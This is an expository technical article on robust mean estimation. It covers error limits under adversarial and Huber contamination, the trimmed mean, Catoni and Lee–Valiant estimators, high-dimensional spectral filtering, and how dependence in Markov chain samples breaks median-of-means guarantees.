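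Suppose the k-th moment is finite. The largest ε fraction of the values can be of order ε^(−1/k), and together they contribute at most order ε × ε^(−1/k) = ε^(1−1/k) to the mean. This bound is √ε for a finite variance, ε^(2/3) for a finite third moment, and ε^(1/3) when only the moment of order 1.5 is finite.

For sub-Gaussian data, the largest ε fraction of values are of order σ√log(1/ε), so the limit falls to order σε√log(1/ε). For example, take two copies of the standard normal distribution and move 2% of the probability to +3 in one and to −3 in the other. Both still have tails below 2e^(−x²/2). A strong adversary can make samples from the two look alike by flipping the sign of half the moved values, which forces an error of about 0.06σ, less than half the limit for finite variance.

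For sub-Gaussian data, the smallest possible error under Huber contamination is of order ε√log(1/ε), the same as for the strong adversary. Lugosi and Mendelson suggest it might be only of order ε, since their attack needs an adversary who can see the data, but Huber's adversary can force the larger error by the same method of adding opposite values. Suppose the data have about 1% of their probability at either +3σ or −3σ. The adversary adds the other value, so an estimator can't tell the two cases apart and must have an error of about 0.03σ in at least one of them. As ε shrinks, the extra value can move outwards in proportion to √log(1/ε), which gives the order above.

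If the clean data are known to be exactly normal, a lump at 3 would reveal the corruption, so the adversary must make one normal distribution look like another with a different mean. Two normal distributions with means 0.050σ apart have total variation distance 0.02, so at 1% corruption the limit is half that gap, 0.025σ. The median reaches this limit, because an adversary with 1% of the data can shift it only to the 51st percentile of the clean observations. The limit for normal data is of order ε, without the logarithm.

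Knowing the range of the data also helps limit the error. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, clip every observation to the known range and take the ordinary average. A false value can then move the average by at most the range divided by N, so the corruption bias is at most about ε times the range. No estimator can improve on this in general. Suppose X is 1 with probability either 0.49 or 0.51, and 0 otherwise. Changing 1% of the data can make both cases look like a fair coin, so any estimator has an error of at least 0.01, or ε times the range, in one of them. Knowing the range is useful only when it is fairly narrow. At 1% corruption, ε times the range is below σ√ε only if the range is less than 10σ. Knowing the maximum doesn't help with payments that are usually a few dollars but could be a million.

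### The trimmed mean

When nobody knows the bounds, the data can supply them. The trimmed mean is one of the oldest robust estimators, and in its classical form it drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest observations and averages the rest. The Lugosi and Mendelson survey credits Oliveira and Orenstein with the first proof that it has the sub-Gaussian error rate on clean heavy-tailed data. Lugosi and Mendelson's own version, which also withstands strong contamination, pulls extreme values in to a cutoff instead of dropping them:

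1. Split the N observations into two halves of n = N/2.
2. Set the trimming fraction θ = 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/n.
3. Sort the first half. The lower cutoff L is the value at rank θn, and the upper cutoff U is the value at rank (1−θ)n.
4. In the second half, replace every value below L by L and every value above U by U. Report the average.

For N = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, θ is 0.10. The cutoffs are roughly the 500th smallest and the 500th largest of the 5,000 values in the first half.

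The proof first bounds the cutoffs, L and U. Even if all the false values are in the first half of the sample, they make up at most θ/4 of it, because θ is at least 8ε. They can shift the ranks a little, but with high probability U still lies between the value that a clean X exceeds with probability 2θ and the value that it exceeds with probability θ/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, U is then at most σ√(2/θ) above the mean, and the same reasoning bounds how far L can be below it. Three sources of error remain in the second half of the sample.

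- **Lost tails.** Clipping removes whatever the clean distribution had beyond the cutoffs. With finite variance, this changes the mean by at most order σ√θ.
- **Chance.** The clipped values are bounded, so Bernstein's inequality applies to their average. It gives an error of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), plus a term of order (U−L) log(1/δ)/n. The term 12 log(4/δ)/n in θ keeps the cutoffs close enough together for this extra term to be no larger in order.
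- **False values.** There are at most 2εn of them, and each moves the average by at most (U−L)/n. Since U−L is at most 2σ√(2/θ) and θ is at least 8ε, the total is at most 2σ√ε.

The sum is of order σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/N)), which matches both limits. Clipping handles heavy tails and corruption together because it restricts how far any one value, genuine or false, can move the average. The choice of θ is a compromise, because moving the cutoffs toward the center reduces how far the adversary can shift the average but also removes more of the tails' contribution to the true mean.

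On sub-Gaussian data, the bias falls to order σε√log(1/ε), which is the best possible. This is because the tails beyond the cutoffs are small and the cutoffs are only about σ√log(1/ε) from the mean.

Lugosi and Mendelson prove an error of at most 10σ√θ, which is 3.2σ in the example, but working out the worst attack directly gives a much smaller bound. If the sample is unlimited, 1% of each half is false, and the statistician clips 2% at each end, the error is at most 0.20σ for any distribution with finite variance. It is about 0.05σ for normal data and 0.06σ for exponential data, where the median of means has an error of 0.11σ with the best block length. The formula for θ prescribes clipping 10% at each end because it includes a factor of 8, which makes the proof easier. Clipping that much reduces the error on normal data to 0.04σ, but it removes too much of a skewed distribution. The error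 on exponential data rises to 0.13σ, and the bound for arbitrary distributions with finite variance rises to 0.35σ.

It also limits how much corruption the theorem covers. The lower cutoff meets the upper one if θ reaches one half, so ε must be below 1/16. De Juan and Mazuelas give the tolerance as 0.13, which matches the weaker requirement that θ be less than 1.

Maity and Mitra adapt the estimator to Huber contamination, where the number of false values is random. They replace ε in the formula by 3ε/2 + 16 log(8/δ)/N and slightly enlarge the second term. The order of the error stays the same, but for N = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 the procedure clips 26% of the data at each end. On exponential data, that much clipping causes an error of about 0.22σ even without corruption.

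### Catoni's estimator

The sample mean is the number y for which the differences X_i − y add up to zero. Catoni keeps this equation but passes each difference through a function ψ that grows slowly:

ψ(a(X₁ − y)) + … + ψ(a(X_N − y)) = 0, where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

For small x, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary observations count almost as they would in the sample mean. Large ones count for much less, since ψ(10) is 4.1 and ψ(1,000) is 13.1. The scale a determines how large an observation must be before it is damped noticeably. For clean data, Catoni sets a to about √(2 log(2/δ)/N)/σ, which is 0.039/σ for N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001. Damping is then slight for observations within 25σ of the mean. In the sample where a single value of 100,000σ moved the sample mean by 10σ, that value moves Catoni's estimate by 0.04σ.

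The logarithm is there for the proof. Bounds of the sub-Gaussian kind usually come from the average of e^(aX), which can be infinite for heavy-tailed data. Exponentiating ψ(aX) instead gives at most 1 + aX + a²X²/2, and the average of that expression involves only the mean and the variance. Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of the whole sum shows that, with probability at least 1−δ/2, the sum is already negative when y is slightly above μ. The sum decreases as y grows, so the solution must lie below that point, and the same argument gives a lower bound. With probability at least 1−δ,

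|μ̂ − μ| ≤ σ√(2 log(2/δ)/(N − 2 log(2/δ))).

For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.039σ, the same as for the sample mean of normal data, compared with 0.150σ for the median of means. The constant √2 is the best possible, but choosing the parameter a requires knowing σ or an upper bound on it.

Catoni distinguishes this problem from classical robust statistics, where the truncation level depends on the amount of contamination. Catoni's level depends on the sample size and is much higher, so it eliminates fewer outliers. Under corruption the estimator needs two changes. First, ψ must be bounded. The version above is unbounded, so an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data can still push the estimate arbitrarily far with enormous values. Catoni's conditions also allow a ψ that is constant at log 2 for x above 1 and at −log 2 for x below −1, which limits the influence of each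 false value. Second, a must be of order √ε/σ, so that the damping starts at around σ/√ε, about where the trimmed mean places its cutoffs.

With this bounded ψ and a = 0.17/σ, Catoni's inequality limits the error to 0.17σ for any distribution with finite variance, given 1% strong contamination and unlimited data. This is close to the lower bound of 0.143σ. De Juan and Mazuelas give 0.36 as the proven tolerance of Catoni's estimator for finite variance.

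### The Lee–Valiant estimator

For clean data, one question remained after Catoni. Could an estimator reach the constant √2 without knowing σ, when the variance is finite but nothing more is? Earlier methods needed either a known variance or a finite kurtosis, which rules out some realistic data. Power laws whose density falls like x^(−s), with s above 3 and at most 5, have a finite variance but an infinite kurtosis. Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, settled the question with an estimator that takes three steps:

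1. Compute a median of means m from log(1/δ) groups.
2. Assign to each observation a discard share min(a(X_i − m)², 1), and choose a so that the shares add up to ⅓ log(1/δ).
3. Replace the discarded share of each observation by m, and average.

In the final average, an observation with share 0.3 therefore contributes 70% of its own value plus 30% of the first estimate, m. For δ = 0.001 the shares add up to 2.3, so the estimator throws out the equivalent of 2.3 observations, whatever N is. The final answer hardly depends on m, so m need not be very accurate.

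The number ⅓ log(1/δ) comes from counting rare events. Suppose an event happens about λ times in a sample, with λ unknown. The count follows a Poisson distribution, which is slightly skewed to the right, so the range of counts with probability above roughly δ is centered at λ + ⅓ log(1/δ). If λ is 100 and δ is 0.001, the range runs from about 65 to 140 and is centered at 102.3. Subtracting 2.3 from the observed count corrects for the skew.

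With probability at least 1−δ, the error is at most σ√(2 log(1/δ)/N), multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 as δ and log(1/δ)/N go to zero. The proof is difficult mainly because each discard share depends on the entire sample, so the final average is not a sum of independent terms. Lee and Valiant rewrite the estimate as the solution of two simultaneous equations, each of which involves a sum of independent terms. The standard bound for the median of means has √32 in place of √2, so that method needs 16 times as many observations to guarantee the same error. This comparison holds in the limit, since the theorem gives no explicit bound on the extra factor at a given N.

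The theorem covers only clean, independent data, and the estimator as defined would fail under 1% corruption. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, it discards the equivalent of only 2.3 observations, although 100 are false. Its first step uses only about seven groups, and the adversary can corrupt all of them. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) studies estimators that also refine a preliminary estimate. It proves error bounds under strong contamination, but assumes that the preliminary estimate is independent of the main sample.

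### How the estimators compare

The table shows how the corruption bias depends on ε, leaving out constants and σ. Most entries are from de Juan and Mazuelas, and a dash means they list no result and the argument above gives none. The last row includes constants and assumes 1% strong contamination, unlimited data and the best choice of block length, trimming fraction or scale. For the median of means, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality improves the earlier guarantee from 0.40σ to 0.34σ.

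| Clean distribution | Smallest possible | Median of means | Trimmed mean | Catoni's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite moment of order 1+r, 0 < r < 1 | ε^(r/(1+r)) | ε^(r/(1+r)) | – | ε^(r/(1+r)) |
| Finite variance | √ε | √ε | √ε | √ε |
| Finite third moment | ε^(2/3) | ε^(2/3) | ε^(2/3) | – |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | ε^(2/3) | ε√log(1/ε) | – |
| Symmetric, with enough values near the median | ε | ε | – | – |
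| Normal | ε | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | – |
| Known bounds, range R | εR | – | εR, with the bounds as cutoffs | – |
| Any finite variance, ε = 1%, with constants | 0.14σ | 0.34σ | 0.20σ | 0.17σ |

The trimmed mean has the smaller order of error on light-tailed data, and the median of means has the smaller order on symmetric data, but some of the differences come from tuning. The trimmed mean's error on normal data has a logarithmic factor because θ shrinks with ε, which moves the cutoffs outward. If the statistician always clips 10% at each end, the cutoffs stay fixed and the bias on normal data is of order ε. But on skewed data, a fixed trimming fraction leaves an error that remains even when ε is zero. Short blocks involve the same tradeoff for the median of means.

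### Many dimensions

Often each observation is a list of d numbers, and the error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and true mean vectors. Applying a robust estimator to each coordinate separately fails in high dimensions because one false observation contains a false value for every coordinate. If the data are normal with independent coordinates of standard deviation σ, and 1% of the observations are false and enormous in all coordinates, each coordinate's median shifts by about 0.013σ. Together these shifts give an error of about 0.013σ√d, which is 1.3σ when d is 10,000.

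Removing observations that are far from the center doesn't help much either. In d dimensions, an uncorrupted normal observation typically lies about σ√d from the mean. As Bahng and Zhang explain, an adversary can put all its false points at that distance in a single direction. No single point looks unusual, but together they move the average by εσ√d.

Dimension does not have to make corruption worse. For normal data with equal variance in every direction, Tukey's median, a point that lies deep inside the data from every direction, has a corruption bias of order ε for any d. For arbitrary distributions with finite variances, Lugosi and Mendelson apply their trimmed mean along every direction and look for a point that agrees with all the results. With probability at least 1−δ, the error is of order

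√(T/N) + √(λ log(1/δ)/N) + √(λε),

where T is the sum of the variances of the coordinates and λ is the largest variance in any direction. Corruption enters only through λ, which can be far smaller than T. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, λ is σ² and T is 10,000σ². The method is impractical, however, because its running time grows exponentially with d, and computing Tukey's median is also hard in the worst case.

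Spectral filtering avoids this by detecting the variance that false points add. If a share ε of the points shifts the average by Δ in some direction, those points must lie about Δ/ε away on average, which adds roughly Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the attack with d = 10,000 and 1% corruption, the false points lie 100σ away, and the variance along their direction is about 100σ² instead of σ². The filter finds the direction in which the data vary most, removes points that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has more variance than clean data should have. The remaining false points can then add only order σ² to the variance, so Δ is at most of order σ√ε, whatever the dimension.

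Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, analyze a version that lowers the weights of points instead of deleting them. Each round reduces a point's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the current center along the direction of greatest variance. A cap on the weights keeps the algorithm from relying on a few points. After a number of rounds proportional to d, the largest variance in any direction is at most 60 times the smallest that any permitted weighting could achieve. The running time is about Nd², and a more elaborate version reduces it to nearly Nd. Hopkins and colleagues also prove that, after some preprocessing, an algorithm for this reweighting problem solves mean estimation for heavy-tailed data. This partly explains why the methods for corruption and for heavy tails are similar, even though researchers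 had developed them largely separately.

Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, found a more general connection that holds for any estimation problem with N independent, identically distributed observations. Suppose a deterministic estimator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 9/10 when a strong adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the data. Then it fails on clean data with probability at most 2e^(−ε²N). If the adversary corrupts a smaller fraction ε′, it fails with probability at most 2e^(−N(ε−ε′)²).

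In the proof, a data set is safe if the estimator gives an acceptable answer however the adversary changes εN of its entries. Safe data sets have total probability at least 9/10. The estimator also succeeds on every data set that differs from a safe one in at most εN entries, because the adversary could have produced it from the safe one. If the observations are independent, then by a classical inequality, all data sets lie this close to any collection of probability at least 9/10, except for a set of probability at most 2e^(−ε²N). The estimator must be deterministic, because one that failed at random 5% of the time could meet the original 9/10 condition, but its failure probability would never fall below 5%.

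With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the failure probability is at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.74, which is almost uninformative. The direct proof for the trimmed mean gives an error of order σ√ε with a failure probability of order e^(−cεN), for a constant c. This is a much better bound on the failure probability when ε is small. For this reason, Cherapanamjeri and Lee present their result for corruption fractions that stay constant as N grows.

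The converse is false. Cherapanamjeri and Lee built an estimator for high-dimensional data that has the optimal error on clean heavy-tailed samples but fails under strong contamination. It computes a good estimate and then deliberately adds an error proportional to a measure of the data's spread. In a clean heavy-tailed sample, extreme values become rare quickly enough to keep this measure small, but an adversary can make it arbitrarily large by placing many points far out. Using an arbitrary heavy-tailed estimator on corrupted data therefore requires first removing nearly all the harmful outliers or limiting their effect, which is most of the work of robust estimation.

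## Why do samples from one Markov chain break the proof?

Every guarantee so far assumes independent observations, but observations from a single run of a Markov chain are correlated. The proof for the median of means uses three facts: every observation has mean μ, the average of B observations has variance σ²/B, and large errors occur independently in different blocks. All three can fail on a Markov chain. A wrong mean at the start of the run matters little, but a larger variance in the block averages can make the median of means converge to the wrong number.

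### The start of the run

Suppose the server from earlier starts quiet, so its first reading averages 20 milliseconds instead of the stationary 40. The next three readings average 28, 32.8 and 35.7. The gap to 40 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each minute, because the chance of a busy minute is 0.7 after a busy one and 0.1 after a quiet one, a difference of 0.6. Over the whole run the shortfall adds up to 50 milliseconds, which lowers the average of 10,000 readings by only 0.005 milliseconds.

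The failure probability doesn't rise much either. Suppose an estimator fails in at most a fraction δ of runs when the chain starts from π. A fraction π(x) of these runs start in state x, so the estimator fails in at most a fraction δ/π(x) of the runs that start there. For a server that always starts busy, this bound is 4δ.

That bound is weak if the starting state is very rare, but the statistician can then discard the early readings, a practice called burn-in. *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (Paulin, 2012) shows that if the statistician drops the first t readings and treats the rest as stationary, the failure probability rises by at most the total variation distance between π and the chain's distribution at that point. For a server that starts busy, this distance is 0.75 × 0.6^t, which is below 10⁻⁶ after 27 minutes. From here on, we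 assume the chain starts from π.

### Correlated readings and the variance of a block

The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of terms. These covariances are zero for independent observations, but a busy minute makes the next few minutes more likely to be busy, so the server's readings have positive covariances. Let ρ_k be the correlation between two readings k steps apart. A block of length B contains B − k such pairs, and each pair counts twice, so the variance of the block average is

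(σ²/B) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/B) ρ_k], with the sum running over k = 1, …, B − 1.

If the correlations die out quickly enough, the bracket approaches the variance inflation factor, v = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), as B grows. The average of a long run of N dependent readings is then about as precise as the average of N/v independent ones.

The simplest case is a chain that takes the values +1 and −1 and flips its sign with probability p at each step. It has mean 0 and variance 1. Neighboring values agree with probability 1 − p and disagree with probability p, so ρ₁ = 1 − 2p, and in general ρ_k = (1 − 2p)^k. Summing the geometric series gives

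v = 1 + 2(1 − 2p)/(2p) = (1 − p)/p.

| Flip probability p | Variance inflation factor v | Independent samples that 10,000 readings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 90,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.43 | 1.33 | 7,540 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1,111 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 10 |

The row for p = 0.43 describes a real coin. Paulin tossed a Singapore 50-cent piece 10,000 times, rejected the hypothesis of independent tosses, and estimated that a toss repeats the previous result with probability 0.57. Dependence causes trouble only when the correlation is positive. At p = 0.9 the chain usually alternates, so neighboring errors cancel and the average is more precise than with independent data.

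Noise that is independent from one reading to the next has an inflation factor of 1. In the server's readings, such noise contributes 100 to the variance. Switching between states contributes the other 1,200, with correlation 0.6^k at lag k and therefore an inflation factor of (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4. The overall factor is (4 × 1,200 + 100)/1,300, or about 3.8, so 10,000 minutes of readings estimate the mean about as precisely as 2,650 independent readings would.

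A larger variance weakens the Chebyshev step of the proof. The earlier example with N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001 used blocks of 178 readings. On the chain with p = 0.01, the average of a block that long has a standard deviation of 0.64σ, instead of 0.075σ for independent readings, so the error bound grows from 0.150σ to 1.27σ. Since σ is 1 and the chain only takes the values ±1, always answering 0 would guarantee a smaller error, of at most 1.

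### A rare state that most blocks miss

On skewed data, blocks that are too short can cause a worse problem than a wider bound. For example, suppose a machine either works (value 0) or is jammed (value 1). Each minute, it jams with probability 0.001 if it is working and recovers with probability 0.009 if it is jammed. The stationary probability of being jammed is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.009) = 0.1, so the true mean is 0.1 and σ is 0.3.

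We now split the record into blocks of 100 minutes. A block contains no jam if the machine is working in the first minute, which has probability 0.9, and keeps working through the next 99 steps, which has probability 0.999⁹⁹, or about 0.906. So about 81.5% of blocks are all zeros, and the median of the block averages is very likely 0. More data makes this wrong answer more likely, because the share of all-zero blocks gets closer to 81.5%.

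| Blocks of 100 readings, true mean 0.1 | Independent draws | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a block average | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Probability that a block is all zeros | 0.00003 | 0.815 |
| Median of means with unlimited blocks | 0.1 | 0 |

The sample mean is much more accurate here. With a million readings, its standard deviation is about 0.004, while the median of means is practically certain to equal exactly 0.

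The failure is easier to understand with an equivalent description of the chain. At each step, the machine keeps its current state with probability 0.99 and otherwise draws a fresh state, which is jammed with probability 0.1 and working with probability 0.9. A working machine then jams with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and a jammed one recovers with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, as before. A block of 100 readings therefore contains only about two independent draws, one at the start and an average of 0.99 afterward. Two independent draws are both zero with probability 0.81, close to the 0.815 probability that all 100 readings in the block are zero.

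The proof breaks at the claim that at most a quarter of the blocks are bad, before the step that needs the blocks to be independent. Dependence between blocks plays no part in this. Restarting the machine from its stationary distribution at the start of every block would make the blocks independent, but the median would still be 0.

Longer blocks solve the problem, but they have to be very long. Most blocks are still all zeros up to a length of 588. Beyond that, the median is above 0, but it can still be well below 0.1 because the block averages remain skewed. The variance inflation factor is (1 + 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) = 199, so each block needs about 28,700 readings for Chebyshev's inequality to guarantee that three quarters of the block averages lie within 0.05 of the mean, compared with 144 for independent draws. Blocks of consecutive readings this long tolerate very little corruption, since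 an adversary who replaces one reading in 57,000 can corrupt half of the blocks.

### Blocks that fail together

Even when each block is usually good, several can be bad together because the blocks are dependent. The last state of one block is one step before the first state of the next, so a machine that works throughout one block is probably still working when the next begins. Hoeffding's inequality for independent events therefore no longer applies to the number of bad blocks.

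The machine never jams in 1,000 minutes with probability 0.9 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.33, and all ten blocks are then zeros. If the blocks were independent, each all zeros with probability 0.815, the probability that all ten are zeros would be only 0.13. The ratio between the two probabilities grows with the length of the run. Over 10,000 minutes, every block is all zeros with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, about 30,000 times the probability for independent blocks. A proof that multiplied the probabilities of separate blocks would badly understate the risk of a rare failure.

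This dependence comes mostly from readings near the boundary between two blocks, so it fades as the blocks get longer. For the ±1 chain with p = 0.01, the averages of neighboring blocks have a correlation of 0.88 for blocks of 10, 0.18 for blocks of 178, and 0.03 for blocks of 1,000. But a small correlation does not by itself prove that joint failures have probability below 10⁻⁶. Proving this requires a bound on how fast the whole future of the chain becomes independent of its past.

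### How fast a chain forgets

The most common measure is the **mixing time** τ_mix, the number of steps needed to bring the chain's distribution within total variation distance 1/4 of π from any starting state. A jammed machine is at distance 0.9 × 0.99^k from π after k steps, which first falls below 1/4 at k = 128. A working machine starts at distance 0.1, already within the threshold, so the mixing time is 128 steps. The threshold of 1/4 is a convention. The distance at least halves with every further mixing time, so 20 mixing times always bring it below 10⁻⁶. For the machine that is 2,560 steps, although 1,365 are enough.

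A block as long as the mixing time may be too short for the median of means. With blocks of 128 readings, 79% of the blocks still contain no readings from the jam. The mixing time is how long the chain takes to forget its starting state, but a block average close to μ requires a block long enough for the chain to forget its state many times.

The **spectral gap** is the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the transition matrix. The largest is 1, so the gap is γ = 1 − λ, where λ is the second largest. A two-state chain that switches with probability a in one direction and b in the other has λ = 1 − a − b. This is 0.6 for the server and 0.99 for the machine, and in both cases correlations shrink by a factor of λ at each step. This definition is meant for reversible chains, which in the long run move from x to y as often as from y to x. Every two-state chain that keeps visiting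 both states is reversible.

For a finite reversible chain, the gap determines the mixing time up to a factor that depends on the rarest state. Here one has to use the absolute gap γ*, which is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than 1. Paulin gives the bounds

(1/γ* − 1) log 2 ≤ τ_mix ≤ (log 4 + log(1/π_min))/(2γ*),

where π_min is the smallest stationary probability of any state. For the machine, γ* = 0.01 and π_min = 0.1, so the mixing time must lie between 69 and 184.

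The two gaps can differ greatly. A ±1 chain that flips at every step has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so γ is 2 but γ* is 0. From a known start it never approaches its stationary distribution, so its mixing time is infinite. Yet the average of N readings is never further than 1/N from the true mean, so a chain with a long mixing time can still give a precise average. For chains that are not reversible, Paulin introduces a "pseudo spectral gap", which is computed from several steps of the chain and of its time reversal and is always at least 1/(2τ_mix).

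**Mixing coefficients** measure dependence directly and also apply to processes that are not Markov chains. The coefficient α(k) is the largest possible difference between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B), where A is any event that depends only on the observations up to some time t, and B is any event that depends only on those from time t + k onward. The stricter coefficient β(k) is, for a stationary Markov chain, the total variation distance between π and the chain's distribution after k steps, averaged over starting states drawn from π.

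If d(k) is the same distance from the worst starting state, then 2α(k) ≤ β(k) ≤ d(k). The machine shows the difference:

| Measure of dependence after k steps | Value for the machine |
|---|---|
| Distance from the worst start, d(k) | 0.9 × 0.99^k |
| β(k) | 0.18 × 0.99^k |
| α(k) | 0.09 × 0.99^k |

If β(k) is small, a proof can replace dependent blocks with independent ones, with only a small probability that the two differ. A small α(k) is a weaker guarantee, but it still limits covariances. If no reading exceeds M in absolute value, two readings k steps apart have covariance at most 4M²α(k). Lovas and Tukora work with α because it is the weakest of the classical mixing conditions and therefore covers the most processes.

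On a finite state space, the choice of mixing measure mainly affects the constants, but on an infinite one it can decide whether a theorem applies. For example, suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus normal noise. The time this process takes to return to typical values grows without limit as the starting value gets larger, so no finite mixing time holds for every start. Its α and β coefficients still fall exponentially, because very large values are rare under π.

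Some well-behaved processes fail even the α condition. Lovas and Tukora mention an autoregression driven by coin flips. A simple version halves the previous value and adds 0 or ½ with equal probability. In binary notation, each step shifts the digits to the right and puts the new coin flip in front, so the present value contains the entire past. α(k) therefore never falls, although the starting value's effect on the size of later values halves at every step.

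### What carries over for clean data

A variance bound still holds under few assumptions. Paulin proves that, for a reversible chain, the sum of N stationary readings has variance at most 2Nσ²/γ, provided only that σ² is finite. For the machine, this gives an inflation factor of at most 200, and the true factor is 199. For non-reversible chains, the corresponding bound implies a factor of at most 8τ_mix. The Chebyshev step of the median-of-means proof therefore still works for heavy-tailed data, with σ²/B multiplied by one of these factors.

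Exponential bounds of Hoeffding's type also carry over, but only for bounded readings. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, prove that if the readings are a function of the state with range R, the average of N of them misses μ by t or more with probability at most

2 exp( −(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) · 2Nt²/R² ).

For a finite reversible chain, λ is the second largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, or 0 if that is negative. The formula is Hoeffding's inequality with N replaced by N(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, it bounds the error of the average by 0.39 for the ±1 chain with p = 0.01, compared with 0.039 for independent signs. The correction cannot be smaller in general, because the variance of the average can grow by a factor of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

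Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the data, so its bound is loose when most readings are the same. Paulin's version of Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the long-run average. For a million readings of the machine and δ = 0.001, it gives an error of at most 0.020, compared with 0.028 from the Hoeffding bound and about 0.014 from a normal approximation. The 2015 version relied on an earlier argument that Fan and colleagues found to be incomplete for infinite state spaces. Paulin's corrected theorem requires a finite state space or an even number of readings.

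Paulin also bounds, in terms of the mixing time, any function of the data that changes only a little when one reading changes. For averages, the bound is Hoeffding's inequality with N replaced by N/(9τ_mix). Applying older theorems reading by reading would have given τ_mix² in place of τ_mix. Paulin avoids the square by cutting the run into pieces about one mixing time long and treating each piece as one observation. The result extends to bounded readings with independent noise, because the state and the noisy reading together form a Markov chain that mixes no more slowly than the original. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) measures convergence by a broader family of distances than total variation and recovers the inequality of Fan and colleagues as a special case.

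With independent data, the boundedness assumption can be relaxed to sub-Gaussian tails while the inequality stays essentially the same. Fan and colleagues proved that this is impossible for Markov chains. Their counterexample is a chain with a standard normal stationary distribution. At each step, it keeps its current value with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one from that distribution. With probability λ^(N−1), all N readings are the same, so their average equals the first reading. The probability that the average exceeds x is therefore at least λ^(N−1) times the probability that one normal draw exceeds x, which falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). A sub-Gaussian bound that improves with N would have to fall like e^(−cNx²) for some fixed c > 0. For any such c, the true probability exceeds this bound when N is large and x is large enough.

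For heavy-tailed readings, Paulin suggests clipping the readings, applying the inequality for bounded values, and adding the probability that any reading lies beyond the cutoffs to the failure probability. When only the variance is known, the resulting error bound is far too loose to be useful. With N = 10,000 and a total failure probability of 0.001, half of it allotted to values beyond the cutoffs, Chebyshev's inequality puts the cutoffs about 4,500σ from the mean. Paulin's Bernstein bound then allows an error of more than 37σ, even if the draws are independent.

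Heavy tails thus rule out a direct fix for the sample mean, as they did for independent data. The median of means has an advantage because each block is either good or bad, however extreme its readings, so an inequality for bounded quantities can still control the number of bad blocks.

### The loss that no estimator avoids

In the worst case, no estimator can recover the precision lost to correlation, because the information is missing from the data. Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Aggarwal (2026) prove this in *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise*, a study of stochastic gradient descent, which improves a guess step by step using noisy measurements of a slope. Their lower bound reduces the problem to estimating a mean.

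Sarkar and colleagues use a "sticky" chain like the machine. At each step it keeps its value with probability 1 − 1/τ and otherwise draws a fresh one, so N steps contain only about N/τ fresh draws. The fresh draws come from the same kind of pair of distributions that set the limit for clean independent data. A draw is nonzero with probability q, and the nonzero value is A in one version of the chain and −A in the other. If the chain starts at 0, it stays there for all N steps with probability (1 − q/τ)^N, which is about 0.88 when q = τ/(8N), the value they choose. When that happens, both versions produce the same N zeros, so any estimate misses one of the two means, qA and −qA, by at least qA.

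Since σ is about A√q, the unavoidable error is about σ√(τ/(8N)). In one of the two versions, every estimator, including randomized ones, has an error at least this large with probability at least 0.44. The chain's mixing time is at most about 1.4τ, so the effective sample size is of order N/τ_mix.

For a small failure probability δ, the same construction gives an unavoidable error of order σ√(τ log(1/δ)/N), which is the sub-Gaussian rate with N/τ in place of N. With N = 10,000, τ = 100 and δ = 0.001, this error is about 0.27σ, ten times the limit for independent draws. If the variance is infinite and only the moment of order 1+r is finite, Sarkar and colleagues obtain an error of order (τ/N)^(r/(1+r)), which is again the rate for independent draws with N/τ in place of N.

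The sample mean of a sticky chain is less accurate than the mean of these N/τ draws. Since v = 2τ − 1, it is only about as accurate as the mean of N/(2τ) independent samples. The extra factor of 2 arises because some draws last much longer than others and get too much weight. A statistician who could identify every fresh draw could count each one once and avoid the factor of 2, but not the factor of τ.

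The argument also works without rare values. Suppose one ±1 chain flips with probability 0.01 in both directions, and another is the same except that it flips from −1 to +1 with probability 0.011. The first has mean 0 and the second has mean 0.048. In 10,000 steps, each chain flips only about 50 times in each direction, give or take several, so we can't reliably tell from the samples which chain produced them. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) uses chains that differ in this way to prove a lower bound for linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of d others. The excess squared prediction error is at least of order τ_mix σ²d/N, compared with σ²d/N for independent data, where σ² is now the variance of the prediction errors.

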